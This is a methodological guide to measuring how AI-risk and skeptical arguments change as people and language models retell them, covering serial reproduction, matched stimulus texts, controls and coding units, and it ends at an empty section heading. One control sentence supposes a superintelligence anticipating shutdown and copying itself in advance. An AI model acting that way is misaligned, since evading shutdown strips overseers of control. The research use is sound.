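# How to Measure Changes in AI Risk Arguments as They Are Retold

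## What it means for an argument to drift

An argument drifts when repeated retelling changes it in a consistent direction. Researchers, company heads and critics have argued for years over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe or take control of the future away from people. Most people encounter these arguments second-hand, in a newspaper article, a conversation with a friend, a forum post or a chatbot's summary. If these retellings regularly omit a "probably" or a premise, people may accept or reject a claim that nobody in the original debate made.

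Measuring this requires a clear idea of what an argument contains. It has premises, which are claims that someone gives as reasons. It has a conclusion. Between them lies an inference, the step that is supposed to lead from the reasons to the conclusion, and words such as "so" and "because" usually mark it. An AI risk argument uses premises to show that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human disempowerment. A short one might run:

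> Companies will probably build AI systems that plan better than people do. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such systems the goals their makers intend. So advanced AI could take control away from humanity.

A skeptical argument gives reasons to think the danger unlikely, manageable or overstated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, sets out the case of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as numbered premises and a conclusion. One strand of it, in paraphrase:

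> People who warn of AI catastrophe imagine systems powerful enough to destroy the world yet so crude that a software bug would throw them off course. A self-contradictory argument cannot be sound science. So the warnings are scientifically unsound.

*Why They Disagree* marks the middle premise as implicit, meaning that Andreessen relies on it without stating it. The AI risk argument also has an unstated premise, that a system which outplans people and pursues the wrong goals would be hard to stop. A reteller who spells out such a premise changes the wording but not the argument. Removing qualifiers such as "probably", "yet" and "could" does change the argument, because they limit how certain or how general a claim is.

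### Four kinds of change

The simplest kind of drift is loss, where a retelling leaves out part of the source text, the original version to which retellings are compared. For example, a reader of the first argument above might tell a friend only that "AI could take over", leaving out both premises. In an alteration, the part remains but in a changed form, as when "nobody yet has a reliable way" becomes "there is no way". An addition is a claim that the source text neither states nor implies, such as a date for the takeover. One edit can be of two kinds. Dropping "probably" from the first premise, for instance, loses a qualifier and also alters the premise, so a scoring scheme needs a rule, set in advance, for counting such edits.

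Texts converge when versions that began far apart become more alike, often because they are all moving towards the same form, which researchers call an attractor. Convergence can be seen only by comparing several texts. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a language model relay ten texts about artificial sweeteners a hundred times over. The texts, which ranged from very hedged to very assertive, started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and ended close to 4.4. Because the hedged texts became more assertive and the assertive ones more hedged, an average over all ten would hide much of the change. An AI risk argument and a skeptical argument could converge in a similar way, both shrinking to the remark that experts disagree.

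### Telling drift from chance

Suppose a source text contains the sentence "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe this century." The first reteller writes "may well cause", the second "will probably cause" and the third "will cause". This could be drift towards certainty, or three careless retellers could have made changes in the same direction by chance. Only a set of retelling chains can distinguish the two explanations. The invented scores below range from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty), and every chain starts from the same sentence.

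| Chain | Source text | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| A2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| A3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average of A** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| B2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Average of B** | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The retellers in group A err equally often in both directions. Chain A1 alone would suggest growing certainty and A2 falling certainty, but the group average stays the same. The argument does drift in group B, where the average rises at every step. The same test applies to a skeptical argument in which "catastrophe is unlikely" becomes "catastrophe is not going to happen". A real study would need far more than four chains.

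The difference has a simple mathematical form. Let $x_t$ be the score after $t$ steps, and let

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is a random error that averages zero and $d$ is a constant push. If $d$ is zero, the expected score stays at $x_0$. The chains still spread apart, and if the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance between chains after $t$ steps is $t\sigma^2$. If $d$ is not zero, the expected score after $t$ steps is $x_0 + td$. An attractor at $a$ replaces the constant push with a pull, $k(a - x_t)$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1. Texts that start below $a$ then rise and texts that start above it fall, which is roughly how the sweetener texts behaved.

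Some changes come from copying error alone. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, review a model in which each person in a chain tries to copy the size of a handaxe and misses by up to 3 percent in either direction, a difference too small to see. The model predicts that the average size will stay the same across chains while the spread grows. When participants resized images of handaxes to match the previous person's, the spread grew as predicted. Stories change differently because people pass on some kinds of information more readily than others. In the chain studies that Derex and colleagues review, people favored negative information over positive, and social information over other kinds. Such preferences push every chain in the same direction.

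The word "drift" can mislead readers who know it from genetics, where it refers to chance. The research group Convergence Analysis uses "memetic drift" in this sense, for randomness in which ideas survive. Change in a consistent direction is closer to "hedge drift", the philosopher Stefan Schubert's term for how claims lose their caveats as they spread.

Drift is separate from changes in length. The retelling "AI will probably come to outplan us, nobody can yet reliably set its goals, and so we could lose control of it" is a little over half as long as the original argument, but it keeps both premises, the inference and all three qualifiers. A two-page version that added a story about killer robots and said "will" instead of "could" in the conclusion would be much longer and less faithful.

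### Bartlett's serial reproduction

The experimental method for observing such changes is what Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, called serial reproduction. He used it in his 1917 dissertation and made it famous in his book *Remembering* (1932). Wagoner recounts in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that Bartlett wanted to know how foreign stories and designs take on familiar shapes when they enter a new group, and that he got the idea for the procedure from the mathematician Norbert Wiener on a walk. A participant read a text twice at normal speed and wrote it out from memory about fifteen minutes later. The next participant saw only that version and reproduced it after fifteen to thirty minutes, and so on.

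Bartlett's best-known text was a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", in which a wounded man dies at sunrise and "something black" comes out of his mouth. In one chain that Wagoner reprints, this became a black thing that rushed out, and then a great black thing that flew. The next reteller made it the man's soul, which "fled black from his mouth" at sunset. After that the blackness disappeared and the soul became a spirit. In the last version the spirit is gone too, and a companion tells the man that he will not die, but he does. The chain contains loss and alteration, and the companion's reassurance looks like an addition. The chain also shows a weakness in the simple equation above, which treats each step's error as independent. Bartlett noticed that a single omission could set off a series of connected changes in later versions.

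Bartlett also tested argumentative passages, and those results matter more for studying AI arguments. Retellers tended to add explanations to stories when events puzzled them, but they tended to drop the reasoning from arguments, leaving only a statement of conventional opinion. Sometimes they reversed the conclusion. It is hard to say how often any of this happened, because Bartlett seldom counted anything and preferred to print whole chains of retellings for readers to judge. The finding is still a strong hint to look for retellings that keep an argument's conclusion but lose the reasons for it.

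Bartlett expected convergence too. The chapter on the method, reprinted in *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), describes how a rumour or story reaches a conventional form as it passes from person to person, and how that form varies between groups. Wagoner reports that Indian and English participants each changed the story in ways distinctive to their group, and that the Indian chains elaborated it more. The attractor may therefore depend on the retellers as much as on the text, so a chain of computer science students may converge on a different version of an AI risk argument than a chain of journalists would.

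The modern linear transmission chain keeps Bartlett's basic design, and later experimenters have run it with people and with language models. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) likens the design to the game of broken telephone. Its great advantage is that the experimenter knows the source text, holds every intermediate version and can assign retellers to conditions at random. With random assignment, if an AI risk argument loses more qualifiers than a skeptical argument of the same length and difficulty, the cause is the material or how people handle it, not differences in who chose to repeat which argument.

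Chain experiments are less realistic than everyday retelling. Derex and colleagues note the common complaint that people outside the laboratory learn repeatedly and from several others, while each person in a chain learns once, from one predecessor. *Misremembering Bartlett*, by Ost and Costall, collects other doubts that Bartlett raised. Participants in an experiment take more care than people do in conversation, so a chain may understate everyday change. The experimental setting also encourages abbreviation, so a chain may overstate loss. And people writing a story out alone have no listeners, whom Bartlett thought the main influence on a spoken retelling. A chain usually doesn't show which arguments people would have repeated unprompted, and it doesn't capture users who press "share" and pass on the exact words.

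### Comparing published texts

The second approach compares published retellings with their sources. Ost and Costall did this for Bartlett's work on memory. Textbooks and specialist works credit Bartlett with showing that memory is a reconstruction and therefore inherently unreliable, but they leave out a qualification that Ost and Costall found in the original. Bartlett's view was that unfamiliar material changes a good deal, while material that fits what a person already knows can be remembered almost unchanged. He also gave examples of strikingly accurate recall.

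The case also shows that measured drift can depend on which sentence is taken as the source text. Bartlett wrote in one place that remembering is "hardly ever really exact" and in another, more cautiously, that recall is a construction "far more generally than is commonly admitted". A coder who compared the textbooks with the first sentence would find many of them fairly faithful. Ost and Costall partly blame Bartlett for overstating the findings. Their examples show that the unqualified version is widespread, but a selection of quotations cannot give a rate.

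*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) matched about 13 million sentences in which one scientific paper reports another with sentences from the cited paper. The matching involves guesswork, because scientists cite whole papers and rarely say which claim they mean. Published texts show how writers present claims to real audiences, under deadlines and with opinions of their own, but they don't record spoken retellings, unpublished versions or what the writer read. When most published texts contain the same simplified claim, it may be impossible to tell from them alone whether many writers simplified it independently or one did and the rest copied.

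### Worry came before measurement

People who write about AI risk were worried about distortion before anyone tried to measure it in their arguments. Much of this concern came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major concern. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan set out a "fidelity model" for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. The model ranks ways of spreading ideas by how much of the original survives. A long conversation ranks high because it has room for many ideas, room for detail, a chance for the listener to respond, and a setting where people can change their minds. A heated political exchange on Twitter lacks all four. Vaughan worried more that some channels force speakers to strip out a message's context than that audiences would mishear it. The Centre became wary of the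 mass media and put more effort into academic publications and meetings in person.

Some readers took the model as a case for staying off social media. A campaigner with years of experience in political social media replied that this does not follow. The campaigner agreed that such platforms are low in fidelity, but argued that people will discuss a movement there whether or not it takes part. If it stays away, the only versions people see will come from acquaintances, opponents and admirers who half remember the idea. The factual question in dispute is whether an official account makes the surrounding retellings more accurate or just gives people more material to distort. Neither side had data, so Vaughan relied on examples and the campaigner on professional experience.

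Both sides had in mind the example of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised it. By its own account, which Convergence Analysis quotes, 80,000 Hours always regarded earning to give as one strategy among many and thought only a minority should pursue it. The public came to see the organisation mainly as the people who tell graduates to earn to give (one headline ran "Join Wall Street. Save the world."), and this put off some who would otherwise have been interested.

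Convergence Analysis explains the change as an evolutionary process in which simplified versions appeared, the media preferred them because they caught attention, and readers remembered them because they were simple. That is plausible, but it combines two processes that are better studied separately, producing new versions and selecting among existing ones. A linear chain isolates the first, because every version goes on to the next person, however dull it is. According to Vaughan, early promoters had themselves given journalists a simplified version. If so, some of the loss happened before any retelling began, and anyone who used the philosophical papers on earning to give as the source text would blame the press for cuts that the idea's own advocates had made.

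Convergence Analysis also imagines an AI example, in which a researcher gives reasons to think carefully about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, and describes reasonable strategies for reducing it. The newspaper stories that spread furthest leave out the strategies and carry a picture of the Terminator and headlines like "AI will cause extinction in next 20 years", which add a date and change the degree of certainty. A skeptic's argument could be distorted too, with "the evidence for this risk is weak so far" appearing in print as "scientists debunk AI doom". Both examples are hypothetical. Convergence Analysis calls many of its claims somewhat speculative and asks for empirical evidence of how often ideas move towards simplicity or salience, and how often this does harm.

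### The evidence gap

As of December 2026, no published chain experiment appears to have used an AI risk argument or a skeptical one. This is based on small searches, which could have missed an unpublished or oddly titled study. The closest work uses other subjects. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied how people's perception of a risk changes as they tell one another about it. Besides sweeteners, Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts included a news report about library renovations and a discussion of data privacy.

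Related results also disagree too much to fill the gap by analogy. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that as language models repeatedly paraphrased medical text, a growing share of the versions expressed more certainty than the original. It left comparable chains of human rewriters to future work. Ghafouri and Ferrara's model, given a different instruction and different texts, made hesitant claims more confident but also made confident claims less so. The medical result suggests that an AI risk argument that says "could" would become more certain with retelling, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's result suggests that a sweeping claim, whether of certain doom or of no danger at all, would become less certain.

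## Choosing and preparing the source arguments

Researchers have no earlier chain experiments on AI arguments to copy, so they must assemble their own source texts. Using a famous argument from each side is the easy option, but the two can differ in style as well as position. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a dense paragraph of technical terms that an AI far more capable than people would likely have reasons to gather resources without limit, and that humanity could quickly become extinct as a result. In *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker imagined a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and advised, "don't build one". If retellers preserved more of Pinker's argument than of Bostrom's, researchers couldn't tell whether this was because it is reassuring or because it is a quip.

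Psychologists call the materials in an experiment its stimuli. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, emphasize that failing to sample stimuli threatens construct validity (whether an experiment measures what its designers think it measures), as well as limiting how widely a result applies. With one text per side, researchers can't separate the effect of the side from the effect of the text.

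### Lists to sample from

A sampling frame is a list from which a researcher draws cases by a fixed rule. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compiled a convenient one for the risk side, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. In four of the ten arguments, people lose control to AI systems because the systems are competent and have the wrong goals, because the systems amount to a superior new species, because people hand them most decisions, or because events become too fast for people to follow. Four others are that AI could give some people the power to impose a future that others would find catastrophic, speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, misbehave because nobody understands its inner workings, or intensify harmful competition. The remaining two are that large impacts tend to bring large risks, and that experts give human extinction or disempowerment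 a substantial probability.

Each entry has two to four numbered lines and at least one counterargument, and most name people who have discussed the argument favorably. The names are partly guesswork, and Nathan Young, one of the compilers, estimated an 80 percent chance that each person endorsed the argument when quoted.

For the skeptical side, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews:

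- The Distraction Argument holds that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies and politicians towards the future. It therefore distracts from the harms AI causes today.
- The Argument from Human Frailty holds that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or malice. People have other reasons to reduce those failings, so scenarios of AI takeover need few resources of their own.
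- The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that a superintelligence would have to pass several points at which people could stop it. People would have to build it, supply it with resources, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and fail to shut it down.

The Distraction Argument is a poor counterargument to most risk arguments because its conclusion is about the debate about AI risk. Someone could accept it and still think that AI will probably destroy humanity.

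Swoboda and colleagues chose these three skeptical arguments because they thought they were the most popular, and they prioritized reconstructing them clearly over capturing exactly what any one skeptic meant. They also found all three unconvincing. AI Impacts tried to give a strong version of its best-known argument. A study that copied both sources would therefore compare a risk argument written to be persuasive with skeptical arguments written by people who reject them. One remedy is to show each draft text to people who accept the argument and ask whether they would endorse it.

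*Why They Disagree* is a broader source that covers both optimistic and pessimistic arguments. It uses language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast between 2018 and 2026. It identifies 209 conclusions about existential risk and groups the reasoning behind them into 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic mechanisms, or causal stories. The most common pessimistic mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, appears in 14 lines of reasoning from 12 speakers. The most common optimistic one, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, appears in 10 lines of reasoning. Of the 70 mechanisms, 29 appear in only one line of reasoning.

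If the sample should represent what listeners hear, each mechanism's chance of being drawn should be proportional to its count, which makes the misaligned superintelligence 14 times as likely to be drawn as a story that one guest told once. But if the sample should represent the range of arguments, every mechanism should have the same chance. The catalog's wording is already a retelling, because models wrote it from summaries of the transcripts, so a researcher who wants the speakers' own words has to go back to the transcripts.

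Academic databases are a tidier source of arguments, but an unbalanced one. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) lists the search terms used to find papers on existential risk from AI and gives the number removed at each stage. The search began with 233 results from two databases, of which 45 were discarded as duplicates, and ended with 81 peer-reviewed papers. Other researchers can repeat or criticise such a search, but it would find many risk arguments and few skeptical ones because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, skeptical arguments appear mainly in the media and seldom in scholarly work.

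Dividing the list of candidate arguments into categories before sampling keeps one kind of argument from filling the sample. For skeptical arguments, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) provides suitable categories by sorting the ways humanity might survive according to whether AI never becomes extremely powerful, has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or remains something people can reliably detect and disable. A researcher could draw at least one argument from each category.

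Entries on a list may also overlap, in which case ten texts drawn from it provide fewer than ten independent tests. AI Impacts warns that several of its ten arguments describe the same route to the same disaster using different concepts. In the forum post *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher answers that list premise by premise and calls the argument about handing over decisions largely a rehash of the one about a superior species.

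Lists of arguments also change between versions. The wiki version of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives experts' typical probability of catastrophe as 5 percent, while the blog version gives 0.4 to 5 percent. A study should therefore save a dated copy of every source.

### Original passages or rewritten texts

Original passages are what people encounter, but they differ in too many ways at once. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* reprints a passage by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that describes a future full of paperclips in 87 conversational words, with the qualifiers "maybe", "sort of", "may not" and "might". Pinker's "Doomsday Computer" passage is 30 words long and has no such qualifiers, so the two passages cannot be compared on how well retellers keep them.

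Rewriting the arguments as lists of premises solves this problem, but few people outside a philosophy class encounter arguments in that form. The rewriting is also itself a retelling, and it can easily change the argument before the experiment starts, as AI Impacts' own versions show. In an early draft of the wiki list, the systems' combined goals "may tend to be bad" and there is "some chance" that the future goes against human interests. In the blog version, humans "won't figure out" how to give AI suitable goals, and AIs will control the future. A researcher who used the blog version as the source text could not observe the loss of those qualifiers, because they were already gone.

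The best compromise is to use rewritten texts for the main comparison and also test a smaller set of originals. If risk arguments lose their qualifiers faster in both sets, the artificial style of the rewritten texts is unlikely to be the cause. If the difference appears only in the rewritten set, it may not hold for the arguments people normally encounter.

### What to match

The two sides should match in length, number of premises, reading difficulty, certainty, vividness and author prestige. Length matters because memory is limited, so a longer text will usually lose a larger share of its content. The number of premises should be matched separately. On the podcast, pessimistic conclusions across all AI topics rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47, so the risk side of an unmatched sample could have more premises to lose. Three-quarters of the conclusions also relied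 on at least one unstated premise. A rewriter who spells out unstated premises on one side should do the same on the other.

Readability formulas such as Flesch–Kincaid, which combines words per sentence with syllables per word, give a rough check on difficulty. They don't detect difficult ideas expressed in short words, so a few test readers should also answer comprehension questions. The easiest way to match certainty is to put the same qualifiers in the same places in each argument.

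Vividness is harder to match, because some arguments come with pictures. The wiki list illustrates the superior-species argument with an orangutan using a stick, and the argument about handing over decisions with Henry VI, a child king surrounded by more competent advisers. People who take no other part in the study can rate how easily they picture each text, and the researcher can revise the texts until their ratings are similar.

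Researchers can easily equalise prestige by giving both texts the same anonymous attribution. Attributing an argument to a real person can also become inaccurate when that person's views change. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, answered fears of extinction by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023, Swoboda and colleagues note, he was warning that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

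Carefully matched stimuli can still differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, reanalysed an experiment on when people find it acceptable to reveal someone's secret, which used 20 pairs of stories meant to differ only in whether the secret act was intentional. The largest effect came from a pair in which a man cut himself, either on purpose because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. The experiment was about punishing wrongdoing, but Simonsohn suspected that readers found it acceptable to reveal the deliberate act because doing so could get the man help. This possibility wasn't visible in the average over all the stories, and Simonsohn noticed it only by looking at the results for each pair. Simonsohn argues that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can often be enough, and that how researchers choose them matters more than how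 many they use.

### A matched pair

The texts below adapt AI Impacts' argument from competent non-aligned agents and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They pair well because both start from the possibility that people might build AI systems with great abilities and harmful goals, but they differ on whether people would stay in control. The more common skeptical argument, that superintelligence is not close, would be a worse match because its premises become outdated. For instance, the 2024 forum reply to AI Impacts includes the claim that AI was nowhere near able to control the future. Someone who softens that claim when retelling it now may be updating it, but a coder would record the change as an error.

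The risk text reads:

> Some experts argue as follows. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own. They will probably fail to give these systems goals that suit humanity. Competition will favor the most capable systems, so AI systems will gain the power to achieve their goals. Therefore, humanity will likely lose control of the future.

The skeptical text reads:

> Some experts argue as follows. People will decide whether to build AI systems with dangerous skills. These systems will probably depend on people for electricity and computer chips. People will notice when a system becomes a threat, so they will switch it off in time. Therefore, humanity will likely keep control of the future.

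Each contains ten argument units: four premises (P), one conclusion (C), two inferential links (L), two qualifiers (Q) and one attribution (A).

| Unit | Risk text | Skeptical text |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some experts argue this | Some experts argue this |
| P1 | People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own | People will decide whether to build AI systems with dangerous skills |
| P2 | People will fail to give these systems goals that suit humanity | These systems will depend on people for electricity and computer chips |
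| Q1 | "probably", limiting P2 | "probably", limiting P2 |
| P3 | Competition will favor the most capable systems | People will notice when a system becomes a threat |
| L1 | "so", from P3 to P4 | "so", from P3 to P4 |
| P4 | AI systems will gain the power to achieve their goals | People will switch the system off in good time |
| L2 | "therefore", from the premises to C | "therefore", from the premises to C |
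| Q2 | "likely", limiting C | "likely", limiting C |
| C | Humanity will lose control of the future | Humanity will keep control of the future |

Qualifiers are separate units so that a coder can record when a retelling keeps a premise but drops its "probably". The scoring rules determine what to do when the premise is dropped too.

Both texts have 55 words in five sentences and score at about a seventh-grade reading level on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, but matching them has drawbacks. The skeptical text covers only three of the five checkpoints. It also follows Schmidt in predicting that people will prevent disaster, whereas Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument concludes only that they can. It uses "probably" and "likely" to match the risk text, whose qualifiers come from AI Impacts' longer account.

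A larger change is that the short risk text leaves out an assumption. AI Impacts assumes that nobody takes further special action against the danger and draws its conclusion "by default". The Checkpoints argument is that people will act. Both originals could therefore be right, since disaster could be likely without further action but unlikely overall because people will act. Without the assumption, the short texts contradict each other. A study of this qualifier should restore "by default" to the risk text and give the skeptical text an equally important condition.

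Some differences remain even after matching. Electricity, chips and an off switch are easier to picture than goals and competition, so more of the skeptical text may survive retelling for reasons unrelated to its skepticism. A second pair could reverse this, with a concrete risk argument and an abstract skeptical one.

### Control texts

Suppose retellers drop "probably" from the risk text more often than from the skeptical text. To find out whether AI has anything to do with it, a researcher needs arguments of the same form on another subject. AI Impacts supplies one by accident: among its counterarguments is the remark that the competent-agents argument also seems to apply to corporations. Only a few words have to change:

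> Some experts argue as follows. People will build large companies that pursue goals on their own. They will probably fail to give these companies goals that suit humanity. Competition will favor the most capable companies, so large companies will gain the power to achieve their goals. Therefore, humanity will likely lose control of the future.

In the skeptical counterpart, companies depend on people for labor and sales, and people break up a threatening company in time. If the company texts show the same gap in lost qualifiers as the AI texts, the gap probably comes from how people generally retell warnings and reassurances. If only the AI texts show it, the gap depends on the subject. The control is imperfect because everyone has dealt with companies, and few readers expect one to take over the future.

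A real, disputed hazard makes a useful second control. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) had 146 participants read articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then tell another person about it. Triclosan arguments differ in form from the matched pair because a chemical has no goals, but researchers can use them to test whether AI arguments change more than those about an ordinary technical risk.

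Another control varies only certainty. A cautious version can replace "probably" and "likely" with "possibly", and a confident version can replace both with "certainly". The wording is slightly stiff, but the premises and length stay the same, whereas deleting the words would shorten the text and leave only eight units. The different starting points also help distinguish a constant push towards confidence from an attractor at a middle level. The confident version should become less certain if there is an attractor, but stay where it is if there is a push.

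The last control adds a counterargument. The risk text gets "Critics reply that power depends on many things besides capability," based on AI Impacts' point that intelligence is only one source of power. The skeptical text gets "Critics reply that dangerous systems will copy themselves in advance," based on Swoboda and colleagues' objection that a superintelligence would expect a shutdown and back itself up. Both sentences have ten words and dispute the step from P3 to P4. The versions without a counterargument need a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "People have discussed this argument in books and public talks." Otherwise any difference could come from the extra words. Retellers may drop the objection, keep it, or let it weaken the conclusion. They might also mistake the critics' view for the argument's conclusion, which could produce reversed conclusions like those Bartlett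 saw.

### Arguments that retellers already know

Someone who has heard the risk argument many times may forget half of the text and fill the gaps from other versions they remember, so the retelling looks faithful although only part of it came from the text. Language models raise the same problem, since their training data may contain many versions of a well-known argument. Familiarity also differs between the two sides. On the podcast, the misaligned superintelligence appeared in 14 lines of reasoning, while the claim that human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk appeared in four.

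A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $c$ be the share of units that a reteller carries over from the text, and let $m$ be the chance that the reteller supplies a missing unit from memory. The retention that a coder observes is

$$R = c + (1-c)m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{R-m}{1-m}.$$

To estimate $m$, the researcher can ask similar people, or the same model, to write out the argument from its name alone. Suppose they produce six of the ten units for the risk text and two of the ten for the skeptical text, and that retellings of both score 0.8. The share carried over is then 0.5 for the risk text and 0.75 for the skeptical text, even though their scores are equal.

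This estimate of $m$ is probably too low, because remembering part of a text helps a reteller recall the rest. A more direct test is to delete a unit from the source text and count how often retellers put it back. Long chains provide the same evidence without a separate test when a premise disappears at one step and returns at a later one, since the later reteller cannot have copied it. However, retellers do not always restore a unit from memory, since a thoughtful reader might work out that the argument requires AI systems to have harmful goals. Deleting the same unit from the company text helps to distinguish memory from inference, because readers could infer the missing premise there too but are less likely to have heard it before.

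Novel arguments go further because they have no familiar version. A researcher could keep the form of the risk text but write about rival guilds on an invented island, though people may then retell it as a story. For language models, new wording isn't enough, because paraphrasing a famous argument doesn't make it unfamiliar.

Altering a premise tests whether a reteller is following the text or remembering the usual argument. In the risk text, P3 might become "Competition will favor the cheapest systems". In the skeptical text, rival AI systems might notice the threat instead of people. If a retelling has "most capable" or "people will notice", the reteller has replaced the altered premise with the usual one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found this kind of replacement when language models were given altered versions of famous puzzles. One puzzle changed the rabbit problem that leads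 to the Fibonacci numbers by describing rabbits as "permanently infertile". One model took this to mean "temporarily infertile" and solved the familiar problem. Another model treated the plain statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typing error.

Some replacements will happen by chance. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with changed rules and compared how often they gave the standard answer with how often they would give it by chance. Even Qwen2.5 32B, one of the larger models tested, went back to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain. Both studies used problem-solving tasks and models that have since been surpassed, so researchers studying retelling have to test their own models for the same tendency. They also need their own baseline, because "most capable" may be the more natural phrase. They can get one by making the same change in the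 invented guild argument. If retellers turn "cheapest" into "most capable" as often there as in the AI text, they are choosing what sounds plausible, with little influence from memory of the AI argument.

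## Dividing an argument into units and scoring a retelling

The matched texts are short enough to divide into ten units by eye. A newspaper column or a two-hour interview is too long for that, and two people who divide one separately will often disagree about its premises. A coding manual has to define what counts as a unit and as a change before anyone scores a retelling.

### Five types of premise

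*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, sorts premises by the kind of claim they make. The examples below paraphrase podcast guests: Andreessen; Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated; and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible.

| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | X is or was the case | With existential risks there is no second chance (Yampolskiy) |
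| Forecast | X will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
| Causal | X brings about, prevents or changes Y | A personal AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts at persuasion (LeCun) |
| Definitional | X counts as Y | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science (Andreessen) |
| Evaluative | X is good, bad, right or wrong | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) |

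Three operators join the premises. A plus sign (+) links premises that work together, an arrow (⇒) runs from premises to what they support, and a caret (^) attaches a value judgment to a claim. One strand of Yampolskiy's argument looks like this:

> (A perpetual motion machine is impossible + controlling superintelligence permanently is like building one) ⇒ nobody can guarantee permanent control.

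The operators show how much a lost premise weakens an argument. Yampolskiy's two premises support his conclusion only together, so a retelling that drops either one loses that strand of the argument. LeCun gives three separate lines of support for the conclusion that catastrophic risks are manageable, so a retelling that drops one still has the other two. A simple count of surviving premises would score both losses the same, so coders should note which premises each inference requires.

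Labeling premises by type also reveals a difference that was missed in matching the two texts. Nearly every premise in the matched pair is a forecast, but the risk text's P3, that competition will favor the most capable systems, is closer to a causal claim. If people tend to leave causal claims unstated, they may omit P3 from their retellings for a reason unrelated to risk. Types also help with individual codes, because a coder who has marked P4 as a forecast is more likely to notice when a retelling turns it into a claim about the present, such as "AI already has the power to achieve its goals".

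### Extracting arguments with language models

Koçak and colleagues divided hundreds of interviews using an ensemble, a group of language models that do the same task and compare results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first cut each transcript into thematic segments of 10 to 20 minutes. Two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately summarized what the guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side. GPT-4.1 checked both summaries against the transcript and merged them.

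The workers next extract the arguments from the merged summary. Each lists the guest's conclusions, finds the stated and unstated premises, gives every premise a type, joins them with the operators and then reviews its own output. An ordinary program checks the structure and sends back faulty chains, such as those with a nonexistent premise type. GPT-4.1 picks the better version or combines the two.

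Two doctoral students checked the results by extracting arguments from thirty of the merged summaries themselves, then reviewing the ensemble's extractions from the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. The researchers then revised the system, and the students reviewed its June 2026 output for the same summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found no invented content.

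This is good evidence that the ensemble can extract arguments from a tidy summary. It is weaker evidence that the chains match the interviews, because the students never compared the chains with the transcripts and so could not have noticed a qualifier lost in summarizing. The second round also reused the summaries from the first, so it did not test how well the revised system handles new material. Finally, the students were judging finished answers, which is easier than agreeing on an answer from scratch. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reports this effect in its own project, where people who reviewed existing analyses agreed with the original coders more often than those coders agreed with one another.

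In one of the remaining differences, a student listed AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that AI would increase inequality and concentrate power as a separate conclusion, while the ensemble made it a premise for the conclusion that debates about aligning artificial general intelligence are a distraction. The student thought both readings reasonable. If a researcher extracted units separately from the source text and each retelling and then compared the lists, a difference like this would look like a change made by the reteller. It is safer to extract the units once from the source text, have people correct the list, and score every retelling against that list.

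### Unstated premises

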